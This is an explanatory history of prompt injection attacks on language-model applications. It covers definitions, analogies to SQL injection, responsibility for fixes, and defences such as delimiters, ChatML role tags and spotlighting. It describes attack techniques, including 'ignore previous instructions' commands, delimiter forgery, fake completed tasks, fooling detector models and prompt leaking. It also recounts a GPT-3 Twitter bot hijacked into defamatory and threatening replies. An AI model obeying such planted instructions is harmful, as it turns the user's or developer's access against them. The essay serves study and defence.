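# How AI developers and security researchers have framed prompt injection since 2022

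## What prompt injection is and who could fix it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This software regularly feeds the model text from strangers, such as web pages, emails, shared files and customer messages. An attacker writes some of that text so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with an older attack on databases. Since then, AI companies, security researchers and government agencies have described it as a coding flaw, a matter of careful wording, a gap in training, a fault of system design and a lasting risk comparable to fraud. These framings imply conflicting views about who should fix it.

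### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Everything the model needs for a task has to go into that sequence. In an email assistant, the sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier conversation and the text of the email, one after the other. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds the model's own reasoning to the list and calls the result "a single continuous stream of tokens".

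Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool (a program that the model can call, for instance to open a web page). In principle, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But the tags go into the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the model processes them in the same way. No separate mechanism stops it from following an instruction in an email. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

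Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much the tags affect a model in practice. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role tags and trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage had. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied them to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. When the tags were correct, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with all the tags removed, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The result therefore depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags.

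A model could misplace a passage internally and still behave well, so Ye and colleagues also compared their readings of the model's internal representations with its behaviour in 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

Models do not obey every instruction planted in their input, though. In another of their tests, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a private file. Most of the models complied in 0 to 2 percent of cases, and gpt-oss-20b in 26 percent. When the researchers added text that gave the same command false authority, compliance rose to between 56 and 70 percent across all the models. The resistance that models learn in training therefore depends on the wording of the command, whereas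 what security engineers call a boundary holds whatever the wording.

### A sentence addressed to the assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The supplier is moving a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday, and has added a last line asking any AI system that summarises the message to include a recipe for leek soup. A person writing the summary would report the new date and perhaps mention the odd line. The model receives the developer's instruction to summarise, the worker's request and the line about soup as tokens in its input, and all of them influence what it writes next. It will probably report the date and leave out the recipe, but it may include the recipe as well.

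An extra recipe harms nobody, but an injection can do more damage when the assistant has access to more. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagined an assistant with full access to its owner's mailbox, and a stranger emailing it to ask for the owner's password-reset messages. Three years after he named the attack, he said nobody knew how to build such an assistant with total safety guarantees.

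The soup line is an indirect injection. Its author has no access to the assistant and only plants text where the assistant will later read it. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV for the recruiter's screening software to act on. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system. Willison's example is a translation application that the developer has instructed to translate whatever follows into French. The user enters a demand for a pirate poem instead of text to translate, and the application follows the user's instruction rather than the developer's.

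Organisations define the term differently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, covers both direct and indirect injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, and counts a direct injection even when the user triggers it by accident. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the attacker is always a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. David C defines the problem as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content and then treating the output as though a robust boundary separated the two. This definition shifts attention from the attacker's deception to the developer's excessive trust in the output.

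Jailbreaking is the attack that people most often confuse with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its developer's content rules, for example by coaxing out information that the model would normally refuse to give. Willison (2024) complained in March of that year that he kept seeing people use one term for the other. By his definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters of the model itself.

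| Attack | Who writes the text | Whose wishes it overrides | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user of the application | The application developer's | The developer, or the organisation running the application |
| Indirect injection | An outsider, through an email, page or file | The user's and the developer's | The user, or whoever owns the data within reach |
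| Jailbreak | A user of the model | The model developer's | People whom the forbidden output could hurt, and the developer's reputation |

Not everyone accepts these distinctions. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. OWASP's 2025 entry still classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, although SC Media reports that the foundation's 2023 description tied the two together more closely. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's text imitates a higher-ranking source. Willison blames the name, because he thinks people who have never heard of SQL injection guess that "prompt injection" means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

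The dispute over terms matters in practice because it affects which company is expected to fix the problem. According to OWASP, developers can mitigate prompt injection with safeguards in system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training. The company that builds an email assistant can add those safeguards, but only the company that trains the model can update its training. Calling a malicious email a jailbreak therefore shifts responsibility from the assistant's developer to the model's developer.

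### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Much of the argument about prompt injection leans on two older problems in computer security, and the first gave it its name.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting text a visitor typed, such as a username, into a command. If the visitor types characters that end the username early and then adds another command, the database runs that command too. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and supply the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

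Filtering suspicious characters out of the input is the weaker alternative. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI consider such techniques brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass. The agencies gave this view in a joint alert in March 2024, after attackers had exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer application and hit thousands of organisations. CISA (2024) complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, although it had been widely known for two decades and effective remedies existed. David C, however, finds the flaw rare in websites today, after a peak around 2010 and a decade of compromises.

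Nobody disputes how to fix SQL injection or who is responsible for doing so. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024) tells developers to use parameterised queries, which separate code from user input. Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. A developer can submit an email to a model in its own field, but the model receives all the fields as one tagged sequence, so they are no longer separate.

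The other comparison comes from operating systems. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold shared time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

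Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user, which it had no way to keep apart. He did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough either, because the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. Engineers first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. A user can hand over only tokens that he holds, so a program that uses the user's token to write its output cannot exceed the user's rights.

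A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a person who lacks it. The email assistant fits this description because it has its owner's permission to read the mailbox, and perhaps to send from it, and a stranger's sentence can steer how it uses that permission. In this view, the permission matters more than the sentence, and an assistant that can only print summaries is of little use to an attacker, however easily it is fooled. The comparison is imperfect because engineers could fix the compiler, whereas David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

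### The parties who could act

At least four parties could help prevent the attack in the leek soup example. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, can train the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text. The application developer decides what the assistant may read and do, and can stop a model that reads mail from strangers from sending mail. The deploying organisation, here the office worker's employer, chose the product, connected it to the company's mail and bears the remaining risk. The worker can give the assistant narrow tasks and check each action before approving it.

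Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of AI dangers, assigns each risk to Model Creators, who train or develop models, to Model Consumers, the software makers who use those models to build products, or to both. The assignment depends on who is responsible for enacting the controls that can mitigate the risk. This works well when one party holds the effective control, as with the programmer who writes a database query, but each party can only partly control prompt injection.

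OpenAI occupies two of the positions, since it trains models and also sells agents and a browser, Atlas, that run on them. It says its own duties include training models to recognise injections, scanning for attempts in real time, sandboxing (confining what the software can touch) and paying outsiders who report new routes of attack. It also asks users to keep the agent away from accounts it does not need, avoid broad requests such as dealing with all their email, and read the details before confirming an action. OpenAI concedes that this guidance may not prevent every injection.

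Willison objects to making users responsible for much of the defense. He criticizes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI assistants, because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers. Tools that are safe alone may be dangerous together, and he does not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to notice. His objection is strong, since Hardy's compiler went wrong in just this way, through a permission that somebody added later. Even a professional could have found the fault only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

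David C wants application developers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic software, which does not depend on the model's judgement. He says the people who own the risk in an organisation should accept that no product will remove it, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OWASP has moved towards the same position, which leaves application developers with work to do however good models become. In its August 2026 list, the foundation advises builders to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model can do when it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

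Blame was simpler in one respect at Tymshare, because the company could change both the compiler and the operating system by itself. An email assistant may combine one company's model with a second company's application and be used by an employee of a third. Each party can point to a measure that another has not taken. Under any framing of the attack, who owes a fix depends partly on what would count as one. If a fix has to do what a parameterised query does for a database, then Willison is right that 99 percent is a failing grade, and a company that can only make attacks less likely to succeed has not supplied one. If it is enough to reduce the damage to a level that an organisation can tolerate, then partial measures count, and the dispute is over how much each party has to contribute.

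## 2022: the attack is named and said to lack a reliable fix

Willison set that demanding standard in September 2022, within a week of naming the attack. He was writing about GPT-3, an OpenAI model that programmers paid to use through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Other people had already found the flaw, and one company had privately reported it to OpenAI four months earlier.

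### From a private report to a hijacked Twitter bot

On 3 May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, emailed OpenAI about a flaw he had found while using GPT-3 to classify text. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for mitigation on 19 May. An encyclopaedia article hosted by PrivacyTools reports that Cefalu called the flaw "command injection", although Preamble's published account uses the later name, "prompt injection". In *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, Preamble says it proposed dividing the model's input into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens to keep system commands apart from user data.

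Ten days after Cefalu's email, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to the equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". Willison later credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months before he did.

The first paper followed on 5 September, when Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) published *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. They wrote 40 prompts that told a model to ignore its earlier instructions and classify an item wrongly. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble, which funded the research. Their evidence on GPT-3 was one screenshot, in which the model rated the wrong class as more likely than the right one by nearly 14 percent. They measured success rates only on three smaller models: 42.5 percent for BERT and 67.5 percent for both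 RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those models fill in missing words and were never trained to follow instructions, so the rates may partly reflect a simpler effect, in which a model is more likely to guess any word that already appears in the text.

Branch and colleagues described their prompts as adversarial examples, the machine-learning term for inputs altered slightly to make a model err. They concluded that models needed adversarial training, which means training on such inputs. On that view, the flaw was in the model, and its developer would have to train it away.

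About a week later, the data researcher Riley Goodside posted a simpler demonstration on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an order to ignore that request and produce a taunt. GPT-3 replied "Haha pwned!!", hacker slang for a victory over someone. It gave the same reply when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks, an early example of the defensive wording that many developers later tried. Willison discussed these examples in his post of 12 September. In an early copy held by the AI Incident Database, he states that the obvious name "is" prompt injection, but in the version now on his site he only proposes the name.

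On 15 September the attack reached a working product. Remoteli.io, a site that collects advertisements for remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Users found that the bot would follow instructions they put in a tweet. It accused a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer, threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work, and disclosed its instructions, which were to respond positively and to write as "we". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people tried the trick before the bot shut down. These were direct injections, and they mainly harmed the company that ran the bot. Because the bot's replies were public, anyone who saw a successful tweet could copy it.

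Preamble published its correspondence with OpenAI on 22 September. The next day Cefalu commented on *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, claiming to have discovered the problem first. He said he had gone public because of the month's news coverage and because people had now used the attack in the wild. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) also credits Preamble with the first systematic documentation of the attack, but it builds on Preamble's research and patent, so it is hardly an independent judgement. Preamble itself credits Willison with the name, so these claims conflict less than they appear to. Cefalu has the earliest dated report, and @himbodhisattva used the term in public before Willison did.

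Preamble stayed silent for months, following the custom in computer security. A researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and the details come out once they can no longer help an attacker. But as Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* concedes, GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix. Meanwhile, neither Preamble nor OpenAI warned companies building products on GPT-3 about a flaw they might have designed around.

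### Willison's argument

Developers who used GPT-3 built each prompt by joining their own instructions to whatever text a user supplied. Willison, a programmer, recognised this as the habit that had caused SQL injection. He was doing it himself in experiments that used GPT-3 to turn plain-English questions into database queries. He also showed that an injected command could make the model print the developer's prompt, which he expected companies to regard as valuable property.

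Since the cause looked the same, he hoped the same fix would work. He wanted an API with one field for instructions and separate named fields for data, which the model would treat differently, as a database does with a parameterised query. He admitted he had no idea whether anyone could build this on a model like GPT-3. A reader, Niel Thiart, soon pointed out that one OpenAI model, text-davinci-edit-001, already took an instruction and an input separately, but injections placed in the input still worked.

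Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*. He wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in other visitors' browsers. But he had no reliable defence against prompt injection and no way to prove that a defence worked. However many automated tests he ran, some unforeseen sentence in some human language might still get through. Each new version of the model might also interpret the prompt differently, so a developer would have to start testing again after every upgrade.

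He quoted a reply from Glyph, an engineer whose security judgement he respected. Glyph argued that defences against older injection attacks work because those attacks exploit syntax mistakes, which a programmer can fix by correcting the syntax. "Prompt injection isn't an error!" he wrote, because instructions to a language model have no formal syntax to get wrong.

Developers join trusted and untrusted text in both SQL injection and prompt injection, but Glyph's objection removes the reason to expect a similar fix. SQL has a formal grammar that determines where a value ends and a command begins, whereas the English sentence "ignore the above" can be an instruction, a quotation, or something a customer wants translated, depending on context. David C of Britain's NCSC rejected the comparison on related grounds in 2025. Willison quoted Glyph with approval but ended his post still hopeful that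 model providers could separate instructions from user input, though he wanted formal research to prove it.

Other readers thought the comparison exaggerated the danger. One commenter on a report about the attack by Hackaday, a technology site, argued that SQL injection can expose everybody's data, whereas a manipulated prompt affects only the session of the person who typed it. That fairly described a translation tool in 2022, but not the remoteli.io bot, which published what it wrote. It became even less accurate once developers let models read other people's text and act on it.

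In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, published the day after that second post, Willison (2022) considered the remedy people suggested to him most often, which was to have a language model inspect incoming text for attacks or inspect the output for signs that an attack had succeeded. He objected that the inspector is open to the same attack. In an example by Marco Buono, the hostile text included a second message asking the detector to report that nothing had happened. GPT-3, acting as the detector, reported that no injection had taken place.

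One example shows that an attacker can defeat a detector, but not how often. An attack that has to deceive two models may well fail more often than an attack on one. Willison's objection is that adding a second model provides no guarantee, because a developer who doesn't know how reliable each model is still doesn't know how reliable the pair is. He also noted that filters can block legitimate text. When web forums stripped out anything resembling HTML to prevent cross-site scripting, users could not discuss HTML. Similarly, a translation service that rejected anything resembling an injection could not translate his own post.

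Later events bore out his doubts about a separate field for data. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the first post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time. In August 2024 he updated the third post to say that most APIs now offered a system prompt, which looked like the interface he had asked for, but that it had not proved completely reliable against instructions in the rest of the text.

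### Does a 99 percent defence fail?

In both of the later posts Willison argued that a defence which works 99 percent of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent until they find it. Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that every one of them fails is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 37 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

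1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

If a defence stops 99 percent of injection attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent over 100 attempts and 95 percent over 300. If it stops 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent over 100 attempts and 63 percent over 1,000.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that this rate is a poor measure on its own because an attacker needs only one success. The paper recommends estimating the probability p that an attack works, and gives roughly 1/p as the number of prompts needed for near-certain success. That estimate is too low, because 1/p is the average number of attempts needed for a first success. When p is small, the chance of succeeding within 1/p attempts is only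 about 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. In real attacks, the chance of eventually succeeding can be lower or higher than this implies. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a failed message a hundred times gains the attacker nothing. A service can also block an account after a few suspicious requests, well before the hundredth attempt. But an attacker can learn from each failure and change the wording. And if the 1 percent consists of particular phrasings that always work, anyone who finds one can reuse it and share it, as the people who baited the remoteli.io bot did.

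Willison had this kind of search in mind, and his argument does not require the attempts to be independent. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, which the security firm NCC Group published in December 2022, illustrates how little effort the search took. The firm tried variations on Goodside's command against GPT-3. Two versions without the word "translate" failed because the model translated them into French, while every version with the word produced the taunt. An attacker whose first wording failed could change the verb and try again within seconds.

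Willison was less strict than his slogan about how much a single successful attack matters. "For some applications, maybe 95% effective mitigations are good enough", he wrote in the same post. He saw little reason to care if a user typed something malicious and privately received a strange answer. He also said filters might be adequate where an application accepts only a restricted kind of language, and he suggested that a person approve actions with dangerous consequences. By the arithmetic above, at least one of 100 independent attempts will almost certainly get past a 95 percent defence, but his exception is still sound because it covers cases in which a success does little harm.

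Willison (2025) returned to the argument after hearing many times that no security fix is 100 percent certain. He replied that parameterised queries do protect a database completely when programmers apply them correctly, and that a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and restore complete protection. CISA's complaints about manufacturers show that SQL injection persists because people fail to apply a fix that works. With prompt injection, a developer can apply every available measure correctly and remain exposed. A partial defence can still be worth having, depending on what the application can do when the defence fails.

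### The first success rates for GPT-3

In September 2022 the evidence on GPT-3 consisted mostly of screenshots. On 17 November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published systematic figures in *Ignore Previous Prompt* and released PromptInject, a program that assembles test attacks from interchangeable parts. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, for tasks such as correcting grammar, and inserted attacks where the user's text would go. Some attacks tried to make the model print a chosen phrase, which the paper called goal hijacking, and others tried to make it reveal the developer's instructions, which it called prompt leaking.

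Perez and Ribeiro report that goal hijacking succeeded 58.6 percent of the time and prompt leaking 23.6 percent against text-davinci-002, the newest version they tested. Hijacking fell to 43.6 percent without a row of characters separating the injected command from the text before it. The standard test tried to make the model print "I hate humans". The success rate rose to 70 percent with a harmless phrase and fell to 49.3 percent with a more violent one. The 58.6 percent figure therefore reflects both the model's tendency to follow injected commands and its tendency to avoid printing unpleasant text.

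Each success rate also depends on only 35 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by almost three percentage points. The attacks were short, handwritten and direct, and the models are now obsolete. The figures show that, at the time, a person with no technical skill could expect to hijack a typical GPT-3 application within a few tries. Perez and Ribeiro also noted that GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, which gives an attacker a reason to repeat a failed command.

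They also concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen carried out a similar study at New York University in 2022, using PromptInject, and published it in 2025 as *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*. They likewise found that larger models were easier to attack. They say they reproduced the earlier results, but the two sets of figures agree less well than that suggests.

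| GPT-3 version, from smallest to largest | Goal hijacking, Perez and Ribeiro | Goal hijacking, Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 13.8% | 26% |
| Babbage | 29.5% | 31% |
| Curie | 23.8% | 18% |
| Davinci | 30.5% (version 001), 58.6% (version 002) | 24.3% (version 003) |

In Sandoval and colleagues' results, Davinci was slightly less vulnerable than Ada, although they write that it appeared four times as vulnerable. Perez and Ribeiro's largest jump in vulnerability is between two versions of Davinci, which points to a change in training at least as much as to size. The two studies do support the weaker claim that a model must be able to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it with one. Attacks on the older GPT-2, which was poor at following instructions, succeeded only about 8 percent of the time.

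The New York group also tried a defence. They put tags around the user's text and trained Ada, Babbage and Curie further on examples where the correct response was to ignore any command between the tags. Goal hijacking fell to zero in all three models, but the test attacks came from a fixed list, and nobody redesigned them to defeat the new training. The researchers acknowledge that later work found limits to such defences.

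### Who had to act

Both descriptions of the attack in 2022 left the fix to the model developer. Branch and colleagues wanted better training, while Willison and Preamble wanted a reliable separation between instructions and data, and only OpenAI could provide either because it controlled GPT-3.

Willison thought application developers should instead wait. He wanted to be confident that he could secure his own software before he committed to releasing it, and he thought that some systems perhaps should not exist until somebody found a robust solution. He was especially wary of applications that publish their response to untrusted text, as the remoteli.io bot did, and of applications that pass the response to a program that runs it as code. His advice was easier to follow in September 2022, when he could still hope that OpenAI would provide a separate data field. After his note of April 2023,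 a developer who took the advice literally might have to wait for a different kind of model.

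## 2022 to 2024: defending by wording the prompt

Developers could immediately change only the text of their own prompts. Prompt hygiene means wording and formatting a prompt so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in the material it reads. Developers usually do this with warnings, quotation marks, delimiters (characters that mark where the material begins and ends) and repeated instructions.

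There is a reasonable case for defending by wording the prompt, since clearer text should help if a model acts on what a text says. When a prompt says "translate this into French" and a stranger's text follows immediately, the model has to work out where the task ends and the material begins. An application developer can remove that ambiguity in minutes, without access to the model's internals, and test the result the same day. Clearer wording can also prevent accidents. In the Microsoft paper *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out that an overeager model may act on an instruction that a document's author meant for a human reader. Nobody is trying to defeat the prompt in such a case, so a better prompt may be enough.

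### Warnings, quotation marks and reminders

The simplest defense is to warn the model that the text may contain instructions and that it must ignore them. Goodside's warning made no difference to GPT-3 in September 2022. Hines and colleagues found that a warning had almost no effect on the later GPT-3.5-Turbo either. It helped text-davinci-003 somewhat, but many attacks still succeeded. The warning and the attack are part of the same sequence of text, and nothing guarantees that the model will give the warning more weight.

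A day after his first examples, Goodside tried quotation marks. He told GPT-3 that the English text would arrive as a string in JSON, a common data format, and GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence instead of obeying it. A program that reads JSON finds the end of a string by a fixed rule, but GPT-3 only predicted what was likely to follow text in that format. Willison recorded an attack by Brian Mastenbrook that got past the quotation marks by imitating a finished translation and then making a new request.

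Other developers repeated their instruction after the untrusted text, which they called the sandwich defence. Many injections include a command to disregard what came before, and that command does not cover a reminder placed afterwards. But an attacker can plan for a reminder. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents in professional work, notes that the method still relies on the model attributing the injection to the retrieved document. The reminder is of little use if the model mistakes the injection for part of the task.

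Developers could also send the text to a model twice, first to ask whether it contained an attack. Willison objected in 2022 that an attacker could deceive the checking model too.

### ChatML and the delimiter dispute

In 2023 OpenAI published documentation for Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, the format that ChatGPT's models read. Earlier GPT models had taken unstructured text. ChatML divided the input into messages with role tags, and special tokens marked where each message began and ended. According to the documentation, this gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could distinguish between instructions from the developer, the user and its own output.

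ChatML was much better at preventing forged messages than at stopping models from obeying commands inside correctly labelled ones. If a developer assembled the whole conversation as a single string, a user could type the characters of a special token and forge a system message. OpenAI compared this to SQL injection, and here the comparison holds, because software can prevent the forgery by adding the special tokens separately from the user's text. Whether a model obeys a command in a correctly labelled message depends on training, and OpenAI conceded that its models gave much more weight to user examples because it had trained them on only a few system messages. It promised models that would be easier to steer through the system message. In the meantime, it suggested that developers whose system message did not work try putting the instructions in a user message, which would give them the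 same rank as the text they were supposed to control.

Security professionals still saw some value in role labels. Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024) called separate roles inherently more secure than a single joined prompt because they give the model a chance to tell the sources apart, though it conceded that everything is still joined together by the time it reaches the model. But OpenAI researchers argued that models often gave system prompts the same priority as text from untrusted users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool*. Willison likewise noted in August 2024 that system prompts had not proved fully reliable.

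The sharpest dispute was over delimiters. In 2023 the education company DeepLearning.AI, in partnership with OpenAI, released a video course called *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*. One slide showed delimiters around a text to be summarised, and the text included a demand for a poem about pandas. The presenters said that because of the delimiters "the model kind of knows" which text to summarise, and so should summarise the demand rather than follow it.

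In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) tried the course's example and found that it worked as described. He then defeated it by including the delimiters in the text, which made the material seem to end early. He acknowledged that developers could easily prevent this by stripping delimiters from the input or generating random ones each time. His next attack contained no delimiters. Like Mastenbrook's, it made the original task look finished and then asked for something else, in this case a poem, which the model wrote. Better delimiters would not have helped, because the hostile text had stayed inside them.

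Willison believed this was the first time OpenAI had published a proposed solution to prompt injection, "and it's a bad one!" The ChatML documentation, whose sample conversation is dated 1 March 2023, had described its solution as a future one.

### How much wording helped GPT-4

Willison had shown that delimiters could fail, but not how often they did. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) provides figures for GPT-4. The researchers put the developer's instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, so role labels already separated the two. They gave GPT-4 seven tasks and attacked each by injecting an instruction to perform one of the seven on other data. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well GPT-4 carried out the attacker's task.

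| Developer's task | No added defence | Delimiters | Reminder after the data | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Correcting grammar | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
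| Detecting spam | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Summarising | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 averaged 0.76 on the seven tasks when the researchers asked it to do them directly. With role labels alone, it did the attacker's task about as well as if the attacker had been its user. Added wording reduced its average on the attacker's tasks by between a third and a half, but barely helped with summarising, the job of the email assistant in the leek soup example. The warning worked best on average, but Hines and colleagues found it nearly useless with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A developer therefore cannot assume that wording tested on one model will work on another.

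The defences also affected ordinary work. Delimiters reduced GPT-4's grammar-correction score from 0.48 to zero. Summaries became worse under all three defences, partly because the model summarised the added instructions along with the text. But accuracy at detecting hate speech rose from 0.79 to 0.88 with any of them.

As a checker, GPT-4 missed none of the attacks in the same benchmark, but it also rejected 15 to 93 percent of harmless texts, depending on the task. A less direct check told the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that followed. If the model didn't repeat the key, it had presumably followed instructions in the text instead. This check missed at most 12 percent of the strongest attacks and rejected at most 7 percent of harmless texts. But it missed up to 86 percent of some simpler attacks, which misled the model on the real task without stopping it from repeating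 the key.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in March 2024, was the most developed form of prompt hygiene. It changes the untrusted text itself, in one of three ways, to remind the model continuously where the text came from. Delimiting puts markers at either end. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the supplier's email would read "delivery^moves^to^Thursday". Encoding converts the whole text into a string of letters and digits, using a code such as base64 that a capable model can read. In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

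To test it, they generated 1,000 documents, each with an embedded instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. By this measure, a faithful summary of the supplier's email with a soup recipe at the end might count as a successful defence. The trends were the same under a looser measure.

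With no defence, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded in 50 to 60 percent of summaries. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about a document rather than summarised it, the rate was 8 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding. Datamarking reduced the rate for GPT-4 to 1 percent on the same question-answering task. On summaries, it reduced the rate for text-davinci-003 from about 40 percent to zero.

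The near-zero attack success rates for encoding came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding and did worse at ordinary tasks. It may have missed some of the planted instructions only because it could not read the documents well. Hines and colleagues advise using encoding only with the most capable models, such as GPT-4. They also distrusted the success rate of below 5 percent that they got by adding worked examples of how to treat an injection, because the examples resembled the test attacks.

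They also advised against plain delimiting, since an attacker who learned the system prompt could copy the markers. They proposed generating a new marker for each request instead. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing it is 1 in N^k. For five characters from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million. This makes forging a boundary impractical, but Willison's last panda attack did not depend on forging one.

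Hines and colleagues explained the remaining weakness by comparing it to one in early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers moved the signals to frequencies that voices do not use. This stopped conversations from triggering them by accident, but people who could reproduce the tones still made free calls. Telephone companies later gave the signals their own channel. Hines and colleagues compared spotlighting to the change of frequency and called it "not perfectly secure". They saw no straightforward way to give current language models a separate channel.

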